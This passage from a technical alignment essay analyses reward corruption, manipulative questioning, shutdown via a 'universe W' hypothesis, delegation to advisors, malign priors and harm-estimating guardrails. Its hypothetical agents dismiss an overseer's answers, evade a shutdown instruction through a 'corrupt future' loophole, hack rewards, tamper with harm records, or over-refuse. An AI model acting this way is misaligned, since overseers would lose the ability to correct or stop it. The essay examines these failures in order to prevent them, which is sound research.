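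Another way past the impossibility result is to assume that corruption has a recognisable pattern. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) shows that an agent can detect the corrupt states and learn the best policy if the corruption is sufficiently "spiky", which roughly means that false rewards differ sharply from those nearby. A single answer that clashed with a user's answers to similar questions might stand out in this way, but gradual persuasion would not, because it would shift the similar answers too.

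### Treating corruption as a dead end

Kosoy would rather keep the agent out of corrupt states than let it pass through them as it learns. In each hypothesis, she replaces every corrupt state with one that gives zero reward and that the agent can never leave. The agent then runs its usual learning algorithm on the altered prior. A high observed reward in a corrupt state can't attract the agent, because none of the altered hypotheses includes that reward.

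This penalises a manipulative question much more heavily than discounting the reply does. Suppose the leading question leaves the programmer uncorrupted with probability *v*, and otherwise leads to the dead end. The question is then worth 2*v*, because the agent scores an average of 2 if the programmer is uncorrupted and 0 otherwise. At *v* = 0.9 the question is worth 1.8, compared with 1.95 for an agent that only discounts the reply. Below *v* = 0.75, the agent prefers to stay silent.

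The AI may also stay silent when ordinary questions carry small risks. If each question has a 1% chance of leading to the dead end, the chance of reaching it within a hundred questions is 63%. Kosoy's basic model treats states as either corrupt or not, but real influence comes in degrees. She agrees that the model is extremely simplified.

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) treats the idea formally and defines a corrupt state as one where both the reward signal and the human advisor stop being reliable. The altered prior doesn't identify these states, so the proof also relies on the agent delegating to an advisor who avoids them. MIRI, a research institute that works on the theory of AI alignment, summarises the result as a guarantee that, under certain assumptions, nobody, including the advisor, will tamper with the agent's reward or advice channel.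 Kosoy says the proof's requirements for the advisor are unrealistic for real-world humans. The agent in the proof observes its reward directly in uncorrupted states, so it doesn't have to infer a user's values from answers.

Rohin Shah agreed that an AI shouldn't explore a state in which somebody has scrambled a person's brain to make them give high rewards, but he doubted whether the agent would have the right hypotheses about corruption. Kosoy replied that an AI capable enough to be dangerous must already have sophisticated models of people, so the prior needed for safety isn't very different from the one needed for capability. Shah suspected that a realistic prior would contain many more hypotheses that lead to capable behaviour than hypotheses that lead to behaviour that is both capable and safe.

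Kosoy's reply is convincing about prediction, since an AI that is good at predicting people will predict that tired users type "anything is fine". The reply is less convincing about which answers the AI should distrust. Two hypotheses can predict the same answers but differ on which ones are corrupt, and better prediction doesn't help the AI choose between them.

### Dismissing an unwelcome answer

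A prior that lets the AI distrust some answers may also lead it to dismiss honest ones. Return to cake or death, and suppose that the agent suspects, with probability *c*, that somebody has coached the programmer to say "cake" regardless. If it hears "cake", the chance that cake is right is 1/(1 + *c*), and the chance that death is right is *c*/(1 + *c*). Three deaths then score higher than one cake if

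$$\frac{3c}{1+c}>\frac{1}{1+c},\qquad\text{that is, if } c>\tfrac13$$

An agent that suspects with 40% probability that the answer is wrong therefore causes three deaths when the programmer says "cake". It hasn't rigged anything, and it has applied probability theory correctly. Because death is easier to score well on, moderate doubt is enough to make the agent overrule the programmer.

A strict Bayesian agent can't raise *c* just because a high value would be convenient, since its suspicion has to come from its prior and its evidence. That protection is weaker in a system whose beliefs come partly from training on scores. The Q-learning agent avoided its parents without explicitly reasoning about them, and a trained system might similarly learn to dismiss unwelcome answers.

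The most unwelcome answer would be an instruction to shut down. Kosoy proposes adding to the prior a hypothesis she calls universe W, which roughly means "all my assumptions are wrong, and I need to shut down immediately". If W is true, shutting down is worth far more than anything else the AI could do. The prior also assumes that the user perfectly understands the question "W?" without explanation, which removes one opportunity for the AI to mislead the user. The AI must shut down whenever it assigns a high enough probability to the user answering yes, if asked, at any uncorrupted point in the future.

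The word "uncorrupted" creates a loophole. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI should shut down if it sees at least a 5% chance that the user would confirm W at some uncorrupted point, and it sees an 8% chance. If it came to believe that three quarters of those futures were corrupt, the figure would fall to 2% and it would keep running. Kosoy closes the loophole by shaping the prior so that corrupt futures favour shutdown too. The AI then can't dismiss the instruction by concluding that anyone who gives it must have been manipulated.

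W can also warn of a bad prior, because its probability rises if the AI notices a striking pattern that contradicts the assumptions its designers built in. The scheme can't help if the user would confirm W only after a catastrophe, such as the AI releasing harmful programs of its own. Kosoy presents it as extra protection for a system that is already close to safe. She would prefer the AI to undo everything it had done and then shut down, but that would require a definition of undoing.

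### When the user's values really change

So far we have assumed that the user has one set of values, which corruption only hides, but real people change their minds. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order some. Her second request isn't obviously invalid, even though it conflicts with the first.

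Kosoy distinguishes two ways a user's judgements can change. The user's beliefs about what they value may improve, which she calls legitimate, or the reward function itself may change, which she calls illegitimate. Alice understands her own interests better if she learns that her diet was making her ill. But if the assistant soothes her worries about her health for months until she stops caring about it, the assistant has replaced one goal with another.

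To build this distinction into the AI's objective, Kosoy treats the user as a set of players in a game, one for each possible history of the AI's actions and observations. Each player judges the AI's whole policy by the user's beliefs and reward function at that moment. The target is an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing the AI's action at its own moment, given what the AI will do at all the others. Regret is the sum of the shortfalls from that equilibrium at the moments that actually occur.

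The user's beliefs about their own future then affect what the AI does. If Alice expects to understand nutrition better next year, the AI has a reason to keep her options open and let her decide then. If she expects to give in to a craving, she has no reason now to want the AI to bring that about. Kosoy argues that the equilibrium policy encourages the user's beliefs to improve and avoids changing the reward function.

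Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that an AI could always tell the two apart. In their example, Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but he rates each later one at +100 because the first has converted him. The same numbers would fit somebody who dreads taking up a sport and comes to love it. Bob's case sounds like manipulation and the other like good advice, so they conclude that the formal structure of such a problem may not be enough to identify the right objective.

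Kosoy's approach can treat the two cases differently because it includes what the user believes about the change, but this makes it depend on how good those beliefs are. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If he is sure that any later doubts about these patterns would be a mistake, an AI that defers to his present view of his future self might help him keep them.

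Some changes of mind are too small and haphazard to fit either category. Kosoy notes that two ordinary questions may get different answers when the AI swaps their order, as in the national service survey. She thinks that if a user's beliefs are so incoherent that several interpretations are equally plausible, learning any of them should be good enough. That seems reasonable if the choice between them is arbitrary. But if the AI can choose the order, it can also choose whichever interpretation is easier to satisfy, so it again has an incentive to steer the answers, though on a smaller scale.

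The guarantee also requires that the AI's prior contains an accurate model of the user's beliefs. If those beliefs are too complex for the AI to model, the regret bound guarantees nothing. Kosoy worries about an AI that is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but not powerful enough to know that it shouldn't. She therefore adds a separate requirement, which she calls low dangerousness. For any event *S* that the AI could observe,

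$$\text{dangerousness}_S=\mathbb E[U(\pi_{\text{base}\to S})]-\mathbb E[U(\pi_{\text{learn}\to S})]$$

Until *S* happens, the first policy follows a fairly safe default and the second follows the learning AI. Both then switch to the best possible policy. If the difference is zero or less, running the AI until *S* has done no lasting damage compared with the default. Kosoy isn't sure that an AI could meet this requirement and still be useful. The AI might become certain of how a user would answer a question, but in the worst case it couldn't be certain that no counterargument would change the answer.

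### What assistance games guarantee

In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the AI and the human share a reward function that only the human knows. This gives the AI a motive to learn the function without a separate list of invalid answers. The AI treats the human's actions as evidence, and it gains nothing by fooling itself, because its score depends on the true reward function, not on what the AI believes it to be.

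The best-known guarantee comes from the off-switch game, which *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines. The AI can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide. If the action is worth *U* and switching off is worth 0, acting has an expected value of E[*U*]. A rational human approves the proposal only if *U* is positive, so proposing is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than either alternative. Suppose the AI believes an action has a 95% chance of being worth 10 and a 5% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 9 and proposing is worth 9.5, so the AI proposes the action.

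Suppose the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, and the AI knows it. Proposing is then worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 10, or 8.5, so the AI acts without asking. That is the right choice if the 10% is accurate. But if the human never makes mistakes, the AI has given up a reliable check because it misjudged the human. The opposite error is also harmful, because an AI that believes a careless human is perfectly rational takes a mistaken approval as proof that the plan is good.

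The post describes two more ways the guarantee can fail. If the game lasts 100 rounds and the human answers the first proposal by telling the AI to switch off, the AI may stay on to propose something else. Giving the human a third reply, "wait", fixes this, because an instruction to switch off then clearly means that no other action is worth trying. The guarantee can also fail if each question takes up the human's time, because the AI will then sometimes act without asking, as most people would probably want. Garber, Subramani and colleagues add in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that earlier results assume the human knows everything the AI knows, which is rarely true in practice.

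A commenter argued that the main problem is a wrong model of how people's actions depend on their values, rather than irrationality itself. An assistance game can cope with an irrational human if the AI knows exactly how that human is irrational. The post's reply accepted that a wrong model is a severe problem and favoured designs that stay uncertain about which model of the human is right, since nobody is likely to eliminate the errors entirely.

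*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows how much depends on this model, because what the AI learns from one human action depends on the human's whole policy, including what the human would have done with different preferences. A user who always picks the first option and a user who compares all of them may both pick the bus, but only the second user's choice is evidence of a preference for buses. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant for a building game alongside a fixed model of the human. This makes a difficult training problem more manageable, but how well the assistant helps a real person then depends partly on how closely that person resembles the model.

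Everitt and colleagues had already shown how corruption could mislead such an assistant. In their example, an AI and a human can be in either of two states. Whenever they are in the second, the AI sees the human trying to stay there. The human may prefer the second state, or may be trying to leave while the second state distorts what the AI sees. Both hypotheses predict the same observations, including how often the human ends up in each state. If the AI considers corruption less likely, it will keep them both in the second state forever, and its regret will be the greatest possible if the human wanted to leave.

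That example is relevant to a dispute that Everitt and colleagues report from conferences. Some researchers argued that a CIRL agent is safe from corruption because it uses its observations only as evidence and has no incentive to falsify them. Others thought it was as vulnerable as an ordinary reinforcement learner. The first group seem to be right about the agent's motive, but the agent can still end up in a corrupt state because all the evidence it receives there indicates that the human likes that state.

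Even an assistant's motive for interfering with what a human sees is less clear once the human has limited information. Emmons and colleagues found two incentives besides the one created by human error. The assistant may hide something to signal what it knows, or to learn the preferences of a human who simply picks whatever has the best immediate result. The paper proves that this last incentive disappears if the human can tell the assistant their preferences through a separate channel. A question channel therefore removes one reason to interfere with what people see, but also creates a new way to influence them.

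Assistance games don't settle which changes in values are legitimate either. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the human's preference to differ from round to round, and even to depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Each round's reward depends on the human's preference in that round, but not on whether the assistant caused that preference to change.

### Crediting an answer to what the user believed

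One way to improve the AI's model of the human is to include what the person believed when giving feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed from the camera's angle to be holding it, so people gave it good marks. Lang and Forré would treat those marks as approval of grasping, because that is what the people thought they saw.

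They describe behaviour by its features, such as "grasps the ball" and "hovers in front of it". If λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is present in some behaviour ξ, and *R* lists how much the person likes each one, the true value of the behaviour is

$$G(\xi)=\langle\lambda(\xi),R\rangle$$

where the brackets mean multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The person sees only an observation *o*, such as a video, and judges it by the features they believe are present, ε(*o*):

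$$G_O(o)=\langle\varepsilon(o),R\rangle$$

Suppose someone gives 5 points to a video in which the hand only hovers, and the AI knows that the person believed it was grasping. The AI can infer that grasping is worth 5, but it learns nothing about the value of hovering. If a second camera shows the hovering from the side and the person gives that video 0, the AI can infer both values. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the beliefs people form about the available observations, suitably combined, cover every combination of features that can occur.

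The same idea would help when a booking assistant gives one-sided background. If the assistant mentions only the train's delays and the user then chooses the bus, it can treat the answer as a choice between the bus and a train that the user expects to be late. It then learns that the user values punctuality, not that they dislike trains. An AI that interprets answers this way gains nothing by misleading the user, provided its model of the user's beliefs is right.

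Nobody has an exact list of the features in a person's head. Lang and Forré show that the AI can use a different model if that model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building such models from large pretrained AI systems, whose internal concepts may translate into human ones. The proposal is theoretical and untested, and it deals with mistaken beliefs about behaviour, so it wouldn't help with a user whose values the AI had changed.

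### Human statements as events to explain

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, apply a similar distrust to nearly everything people say. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training, another process labels measurements, proofs and the results of running code as facts. It labels almost everything else as a communication act, a record that a certain person made a certain claim in a certain context.

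Bengio writes in *Introducing LawZero* that what people say or write is "not taken as truths but as observations of their actions". If a user says "I prefer the bus", the system records as fact only that the user said so. The claim itself becomes a latent variable. The system never observes it directly, but estimates its probability because it might explain the record. Tiredness or a leading question could also explain the record. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, each record includes who made the statement, where and when. These details could help the system tell a considered answer from one typed at the end of a long questionnaire.

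This is close to Kosoy's altered prior, but it covers all kinds of human text and doesn't need a list of manipulative questions. It still depends on assumptions that the AI can't check from the answers it gets. Bengio and colleagues assume that when many people make a claim, the best explanation will usually be that the claim is true, because one fact can account for statements from many sources. They say this premise needs empirical testing. It seems more plausible for the boiling point of water than for one user's taste in travel, where every statement comes from the same person and a single influence could have shaped them all. They also require that nobody has selected the data adversarially. They specify what the sorting process must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

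Preferences are also difficult because the accuracy argument covers only claims that are definitely true or false. Bengio and colleagues would have the system record "Red is the best color" as something a person said, and they don't claim that it would converge on moral truth. The system could still estimate whether a particular user would choose the bus under stated conditions, but a designer would have to decide which conditions reveal what the user really wants.

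Their more distinctive protection is in the training. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions, so it has no incentive to prefer a user who is easy to satisfy. It also doesn't choose what to ask. If the designers want it to help run a question channel, they need separate code around the predictor to choose the questions, and Bengio and colleagues' argument doesn't cover the safety of agents built that way. If that code picked questions by how well the AI would score after receiving the answers, the incentive to steer them would depend on whether the code used the predictor's estimates to interpret the answers or simply treated them as true.

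## Acting only when every credible hypothesis calls it safe

An AI that interprets every answer correctly can still ask a disastrous question if it mispredicts the question's effects. A malicious hypothesis exploits this weakness by predicting well until a false prediction serves its goals. Interpreting the reply carefully can't prevent the damage, because asking the question causes it. Kosoy's defence is to let the AI act only when the action is safe according to every hypothesis the AI still considers credible.

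### Why a prior might contain malicious hypotheses

The Solomonoff prior gives a program of *n* bits a weight of about $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. A physical account of what an AI's camera sees has to specify the laws of physics and a rule that picks out this camera from everything else in the universe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the laws take 400 bits and the rule takes 300. Then imagine a universe with simpler laws, whose inhabitants simulate our world and display the camera's images somewhere that is easy to specify. If their laws take 350 bits and the location takes 200, an account of the images as output from that simulation is 150 bits shorter, so it starts with $2^{150}$ times the weight. It makes the same predictions as the physical account until the inhabitants decide to change the simulation.

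Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument at length. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a further advantage the simulators have. They can work out that somebody is feeding the data to a Solomonoff predictor with a particular prior, and the predictor can't use that fact itself. David Matolcsi thinks the details of Solomonoff's theory matter little, and he gives a more general version of the argument in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*.

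Several people have doubted the malign prior argument. Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, says he once thought such a prior was just good reasoning. If it gives serious weight to the possibility that somebody is simulating the AI and will interfere, he reasoned, then people should take that possibility seriously too, and it isn't really an attack. He has since changed his mind somewhat. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, wrote that the argument had never made sense to them, and asked whether they had misunderstood it or it had a gap that critics had missed.

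Solomonoff induction also can't run on any real computer, and its approximations might not have the problem. A commenter on Wyeth's post replied that limiting the programs to a fixed length and running time still keeps close analogues of the theory's main properties. One of these properties is that, with enough data, the predictor does as well as the best program available to it. This gives a more mathematical reason to doubt the problem, because a malicious hypothesis should then have no influence. In the limited version, the predictor's total error exceeds that of an efficient program by at most the program's length in bits.

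That still leaves room for many errors. If the correct program takes 1,000 bits, and a false prediction gives what actually happens only a 1 in 1,000 chance, each error uses up about 10 bits, so the bound permits about a hundred of them. A weather forecaster could tolerate that many, but a question that permanently changes the user is a trap, and a single error could lead the AI to ask it.

It is also unclear how closely a trained system would resemble such a predictor. Rohin Shah doubted that the implicit prior of a real AI would look anything like the Solomonoff prior. Kosoy thought the two would have to be somewhat similar, because any reasonable algorithm favours simple hypotheses and a capable one has to consider a very wide range of them. Her defence doesn't depend on who is right, because it works the same way against a hypothesis that is wrong by accident.

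### Delegation step by step

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy gives the AI an advisor, who could be a human. In every round, the AI either acts directly or delegates that decision to the advisor. An action has the same effect on the world whether the AI or the advisor takes it. After delegating, the AI sees what the advisor did and what happened next.

Each hypothesis has two parts, a model of how the world responds to actions and a model of how the advisor behaves in each state. The reward function is the same in all of them, and the AI knows it. The AI starts by giving *N* hypotheses equal probability. It then repeats these steps:

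1. At the start of each interval of *T* rounds, it samples one hypothesis at random, using its current probabilities.
2. In each round, it proposes an action that is best in the long run under the sampled hypothesis.
3. It checks the proposal against every surviving hypothesis. If any of them gives the advisor zero probability of taking that action in this state, the AI delegates. Otherwise it takes the action.
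4. It observes the result and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. If it delegated, the advisor's choice counts as evidence too.
5. It discards every hypothesis whose probability is below a threshold η, and rescales the rest.

If the AI discards the sampled hypothesis partway through an interval, it no longer has a plan to follow. Until the interval ends, it takes any action that the advisor might take according to every surviving hypothesis, and delegates if there is no such action.

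Step 3 checks the advisor's behaviour because Kosoy assumes the advisor never enters a trap. If the advisor sometimes takes an action in a given state, that action can't be a trap there. So as long as the true hypothesis hasn't been ruled out, any action that passes the check is safe.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), describe Kosoy's agent as taking an action in a state only if it has seen the advisor take it there. This is slightly simplified, because although seeing the advisor take the action rules out every hypothesis under which the advisor never would, the agent can also rule out those hypotheses with evidence from other states.

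Step 5 discards the least likely hypotheses, even though one of them might be true. Without this step, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could make the AI delegate forever. Kosoy says that discarding such hypotheses lets the AI take calculated risks.

### One true hypothesis and one malicious one

Suppose the booking assistant has two hypotheses and a threshold of 1%. Under the true hypothesis, one oddly specific question would permanently convince the user that trains are dangerous, and the advisor always asks a plain question instead. Under the malicious hypothesis, the odd question is harmless and very informative, and the advisor asks it 60% of the time. After a lucky run of predictions, the malicious hypothesis has a probability of 90%.

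The assistant will probably sample the malicious hypothesis and propose the odd question. Under the true hypothesis, the advisor has zero probability of asking it, so the assistant delegates, and the advisor asks the plain question. The advisor was certain to do this under the true hypothesis and had a 40% chance of doing it under the malicious one. Bayes' rule multiplies 0.1 by 1 and 0.9 by 0.4, so the probability of the true hypothesis rises from 10% to 22%. After eight such delegations, the probability of the malicious hypothesis is below 1%, and the assistant discards it without ever having asked the odd question.

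A malicious hypothesis would last longer if it predicted that the advisor rarely asks the odd question. But the prediction can't be too low, because the AI proposes only actions that the advisor would take with a probability above some minimum ε under the sampled hypothesis. If ε is 10% and the hypothesis predicts 11%, the assistant needs 59 delegations to discard it instead of eight.

The threshold can also hurt the user by making the AI discard the true hypothesis. If the lucky run had pushed that hypothesis down to 0.9%, the assistant would have discarded it, and nothing would have stopped the odd question. The chance that the AI ever discards the true hypothesis, averaged over which hypothesis is true, is at most η(*N* − 1). With two hypotheses and a threshold of 1%, that bound is 1%. Keeping the bound at 1% with a thousand hypotheses requires a threshold of about 0.001%, so the AI has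 to take much less likely hypotheses seriously.

### What the proof needs and what it gives

Kosoy proves her result for finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, with the true hypothesis among them. Every hypothesis must also describe a "sane" advisor, meaning one who, in every state, avoids actions that destroy long-run value and has a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. The second condition is there because the AI can't learn that a good action is safe if the advisor never takes it.

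A sane advisor can be quite bad at the job. If no action is dangerous and ε is small enough, even an advisor who acts at random counts as sane. An AI that always delegated to such an advisor would be safe, but its regret would stay high. The result is stronger than a guarantee that the AI will copy the advisor, because the AI has to learn to do better than the advisor.

The regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

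$$C\left(N^6\,\ln N\,\Big(\frac1\epsilon+|A|\Big)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

Here |*A*| is the number of actions, $\bar t$ measures how bad a recoverable mistake can be, and *C* is a constant that the paper doesn't calculate. With a discount factor of γ, the AI looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead. To halve the bound, 1 − γ has to shrink by a factor of 16, so an assistant that plans 100 weeks ahead would have to plan 1,600 weeks ahead. Making the horizon 16 times longer only doubles the number of delegations, so the advisor's share of the decisions falls to an eighth of what it was.

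The number of hypotheses, *N*, is a bigger problem. The bound grows roughly as $N^{1.5}$, so doubling *N* multiplies it by about 2.8, and offsetting that requires a horizon 64 times longer. With 1,000 hypotheses, the factor of $N^6$ alone requires a horizon of $10^{18}$ rounds, or about 30 billion years at one decision per second. This guarantee is for whichever hypothesis is worst for the AI. Averaged over the hypotheses, the bound grows only as the square root of *N*, and the corresponding horizon is a million rounds, or less than 12 days.

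These figures are upper limits, and the algorithm may do far better. For two equally likely hypotheses, with η at 1% and ε at 10%, one step of the proof gives an upper limit of about 1,800 on the expected number of delegations, but eight were enough in the example above. A designer must also choose η and *T* in advance for a particular horizon.

The AI knows the reward function from the start, so the theorem covers acting safely but not learning values. To protect a question channel, a designer could treat each question as an action and rely on an advisor who asks questions only in acceptable ways. MIRI's *New paper* (2019) notes that the same protection from traps keeps the agent from modifying itself harmfully. It also describes a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the advisor couldn't handle alone.

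Real advisors would struggle to meet the condition. Even the psychologists in Järvilehto and colleagues' study often suggested an answer in their questions. Few such questions do lasting damage, but if an advisor asks one that does one time in a hundred, the AI could ask it every time, because Step 3 tests only whether the advisor might ever ask it. Kosoy has said that the result extends easily to an advisor who sometimes takes unsafe actions, as long as the probability of those actions is far below ε.

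### Does the threshold do the same work as a distrustful prior?

Kosoy said the confidence threshold is usually a computationally efficient way to implement the altered prior, in which corrupt states become dead ends worth nothing. The efficiency claim seems right, because an agent that fully used the altered prior would have to plan for every belief it might hold after every possible reply. Her algorithm plans for one hypothesis at a time, then checks a single action against every surviving hypothesis.

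The two methods can make different decisions. The booking assistant averaged 6.8 points per trip without asking and 8.6 after an honest question. Suppose the benefit is permanent, but the question leads to a dead end with probability *p*. With the altered prior, asking is worth 8.6(1 − *p*) per trip, so the assistant asks if *p* is below 21%. With a threshold of 1%, it delegates if the hypothesis predicting the dead end has a probability of at least 1%. The threshold is therefore more cautious when *p* is between 1% and 21%.

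If the question improves only one booking, the altered prior can be more cautious than a fixed threshold. The assistant would gain 1.8 points once and risk losing 6.8 points a week. Over 1,000 weeks, the question is worth asking only if *p* is below about 0.03%. With a fixed threshold of 1%, the assistant would discard the hypothesis that predicts this loss, and ask, at any *p* below 1%. So the threshold approximates the altered prior only if the designer sets it according to what the AI can gain and lose.

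The threshold and the altered prior differ most when a hypothesis is malicious. Suppose again that the malicious hypothesis has a probability of 90% and predicts that the odd question will raise the average to 10 points per trip, while the true hypothesis treats the question as a dead end. An agent with the altered prior values the odd question at 0.9 × 10, or 9 points, and prefers it to the plain question, which is worth 8.6. Marking corrupt states inside each hypothesis doesn't help here, because the malicious hypothesis doesn't mark its own question as corrupt. The threshold does help, because a hypothesis with a 10% probability can block an action however high a score the other hypotheses predict, so it protects against malicious hypotheses in a way the altered prior doesn't.

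### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah's doubt about whether the AI would have the right hypotheses applies strongly to this defence, because only the true hypothesis is sure to block a malicious one. In the same exchange, he asked whether traps deserve so much attention. He thought an AI was extremely unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and worried more about one that did so on purpose.

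Kosoy replied that most deliberate catastrophes can also be seen as the result of ignorance. An AI that hacks its own reward channel lacks the true model of corruption. An AI that follows a malicious hypothesis doesn't know that the hypothesis's prediction is false, even if the hypothesis itself behaves like a schemer. When the malicious hypothesis makes its false prediction, the AI's hypotheses disagree about an important action, so the AI delegates to the advisor, whose choice counts as evidence against the malicious hypothesis.

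Shah didn't see how this would prevent reward hacking, because the AI has a fixed reward function and can't learn that it should be optimising a different one. Kosoy agreed that corrupt rewards require a different prior, but considered the change to the algorithm rather trivial.

His hardest case was a plan that the advisor doesn't understand. Suppose an AI that maximises paperclips builds a complicated gadget, and the advisor doesn't realise that it is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy expects that an advisor wouldn't do strange and complicated things without understanding them, which means the AI couldn't do them either. To avoid ruling out every complicated plan, she would have the advisor keep a diary and write down the reasoning before acting on one. The AI would also have to write an explanation, one that the advisor could have written.

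She conceded that the diary alone wouldn't prevent manipulation, because the AI could write down only the arguments for a plan. An assistant that mentions only the train's delays does the same thing on a smaller scale. She hoped to strengthen the scheme with ideas from debate, an approach in which AI systems argue opposite sides for a human judge.

The theorem requires more than this reply suggests, because the advisor must avoid even traps they don't recognise. An advisor who sticks to familiar actions might manage that, but the AI would then have few actions available. If the advisor would unknowingly help to assemble the gadget, the assumption is false and the guarantee does not apply.

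Shah also asked whether delegation makes an AI any safer than having a human review everything it does. Kosoy said the current version is more or less a way to get a conservative version of that review with less human effort. In a softer version, related to quantilization, she would limit how far the AI's behaviour can depart from the advisor's, so that it does what the advisor would do at their best.

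### Assuming the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case. The agent keeps just enough of its most probable world models for their combined probability to exceed a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case score across those models. To decide whether to ask for help, it samples one world model and one model of its mentor, and calculates the score the mentor would get. The mentor takes the next action if that score exceeds the agent's own worst-case score by more than a random margin, or if the agent's own score is zero.

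They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause any event that a program can recognise within set limits of time and memory. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent. The proof uses a hypothesis built much like a malicious one. It matches the true model exactly until the event happens, then assigns zero reward forever. No evidence can count against it before the event, so it stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that would immediately cause the event therefore has a worst-case score of zero, so the agent either finds a better plan or asks for help.

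The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/(*cw*), where *w* is the prior probability of the true model and *c* is the weight of its altered copy relative to the original. If *w* is 1 in 1,000 and *c* is 1 in 100, the agent's pessimism, β, has to be 99.99999% to keep this limit at 1%.

For a question channel, the event could be a question that permanently misleads the user. This is attractive because the designer doesn't need to define manipulation. But the guarantee covers such questions only if some program within the set limits can recognise them and the mentor has never asked one, since that would set a precedent.

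### Copying the person, and asking when the models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an AI that imitates a demonstrator instead of pursuing a goal. The imitator keeps a set of leading models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose one model predicts a plain question with 70% probability and an open one with 30%, while another predicts 50% for each. The imitator then asks the plain question with 50% probability and the open question with 30%, and asks the demonstrator to act the remaining 20% of the time.

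This rule deals better with a demonstrator's rare mistakes. If the demonstrator asks a harmful question one time in a hundred, the imitator chooses that question on its own at most one time in a hundred, as long as the true model is among the leading ones. The imitator also has no score to raise, so it gains nothing from easy answers. But it doesn't try to ask better questions than the person it copies. In an online exchange about this kind of imitator, Kosoy said her own assumptions were stronger because she was aiming for near-optimal results, which the advisor doesn't achieve.

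Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency, where it had to learn an agent's restaurant choices for three clients. The clients would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. There were 531,441 possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only three steps in eight called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

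The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. It limits the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, and with this experiment's settings the limit is about $10^{50}$. The sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length, so the theorem alone wouldn't rule out asking at every step. The guarantee against losing the true model is much stronger, with a failure probability of about 5 in a billion. The experiment is a favourable case, because the demonstrator was one of the models and her tastes never changed.

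### Estimating the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, put the check in a separate guardrail. It calculates a cautious estimate of the probability that an action will cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. Suppose the guardrail has three theories about a proposed question:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm under it |
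|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% |
| B | 9% | 30% |
| C | 1% | 100% |

The average chance of harm is 4.6%, so a guardrail that averages and rejects anything above 10% would allow the question. The cautious rule goes down the list from the most likely theory and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total. Its estimate is the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. If α is 5%, it keeps A and B, and the estimate is 30%. If α is 0.5%, it also keeps C, and the estimate is 100%. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is small enough compared with the prior probability of the true theory, the estimate will probably never fall below the true chance of harm. The proof holds even when the data depend on the AI's earlier actions, as the answers to its questions do.

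They tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. An agent played 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. Adjusting α therefore let the designers trade reward for safety. At middle settings, though, the rule performed much like the guardrail that simply averages, and sometimes had both more deaths and lower rewards.

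Bengio and colleagues also consider tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. As long as the recording works, both predict the same data, so no amount of evidence favours the right one. With a small enough α, however, the guardrail will probably keep both, and it can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harm under the right theory. The same reasoning would apply to a question that makes a form store its default reply.

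A guardrail of this kind doesn't learn from an advisor. In the experiment, the game ends when the guardrail rejects every action. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, to make the guardrail less overcautious. They also worry that if a neural network estimates the risk, an agent could learn to find loopholes in the estimates.

### Golden handcuffs

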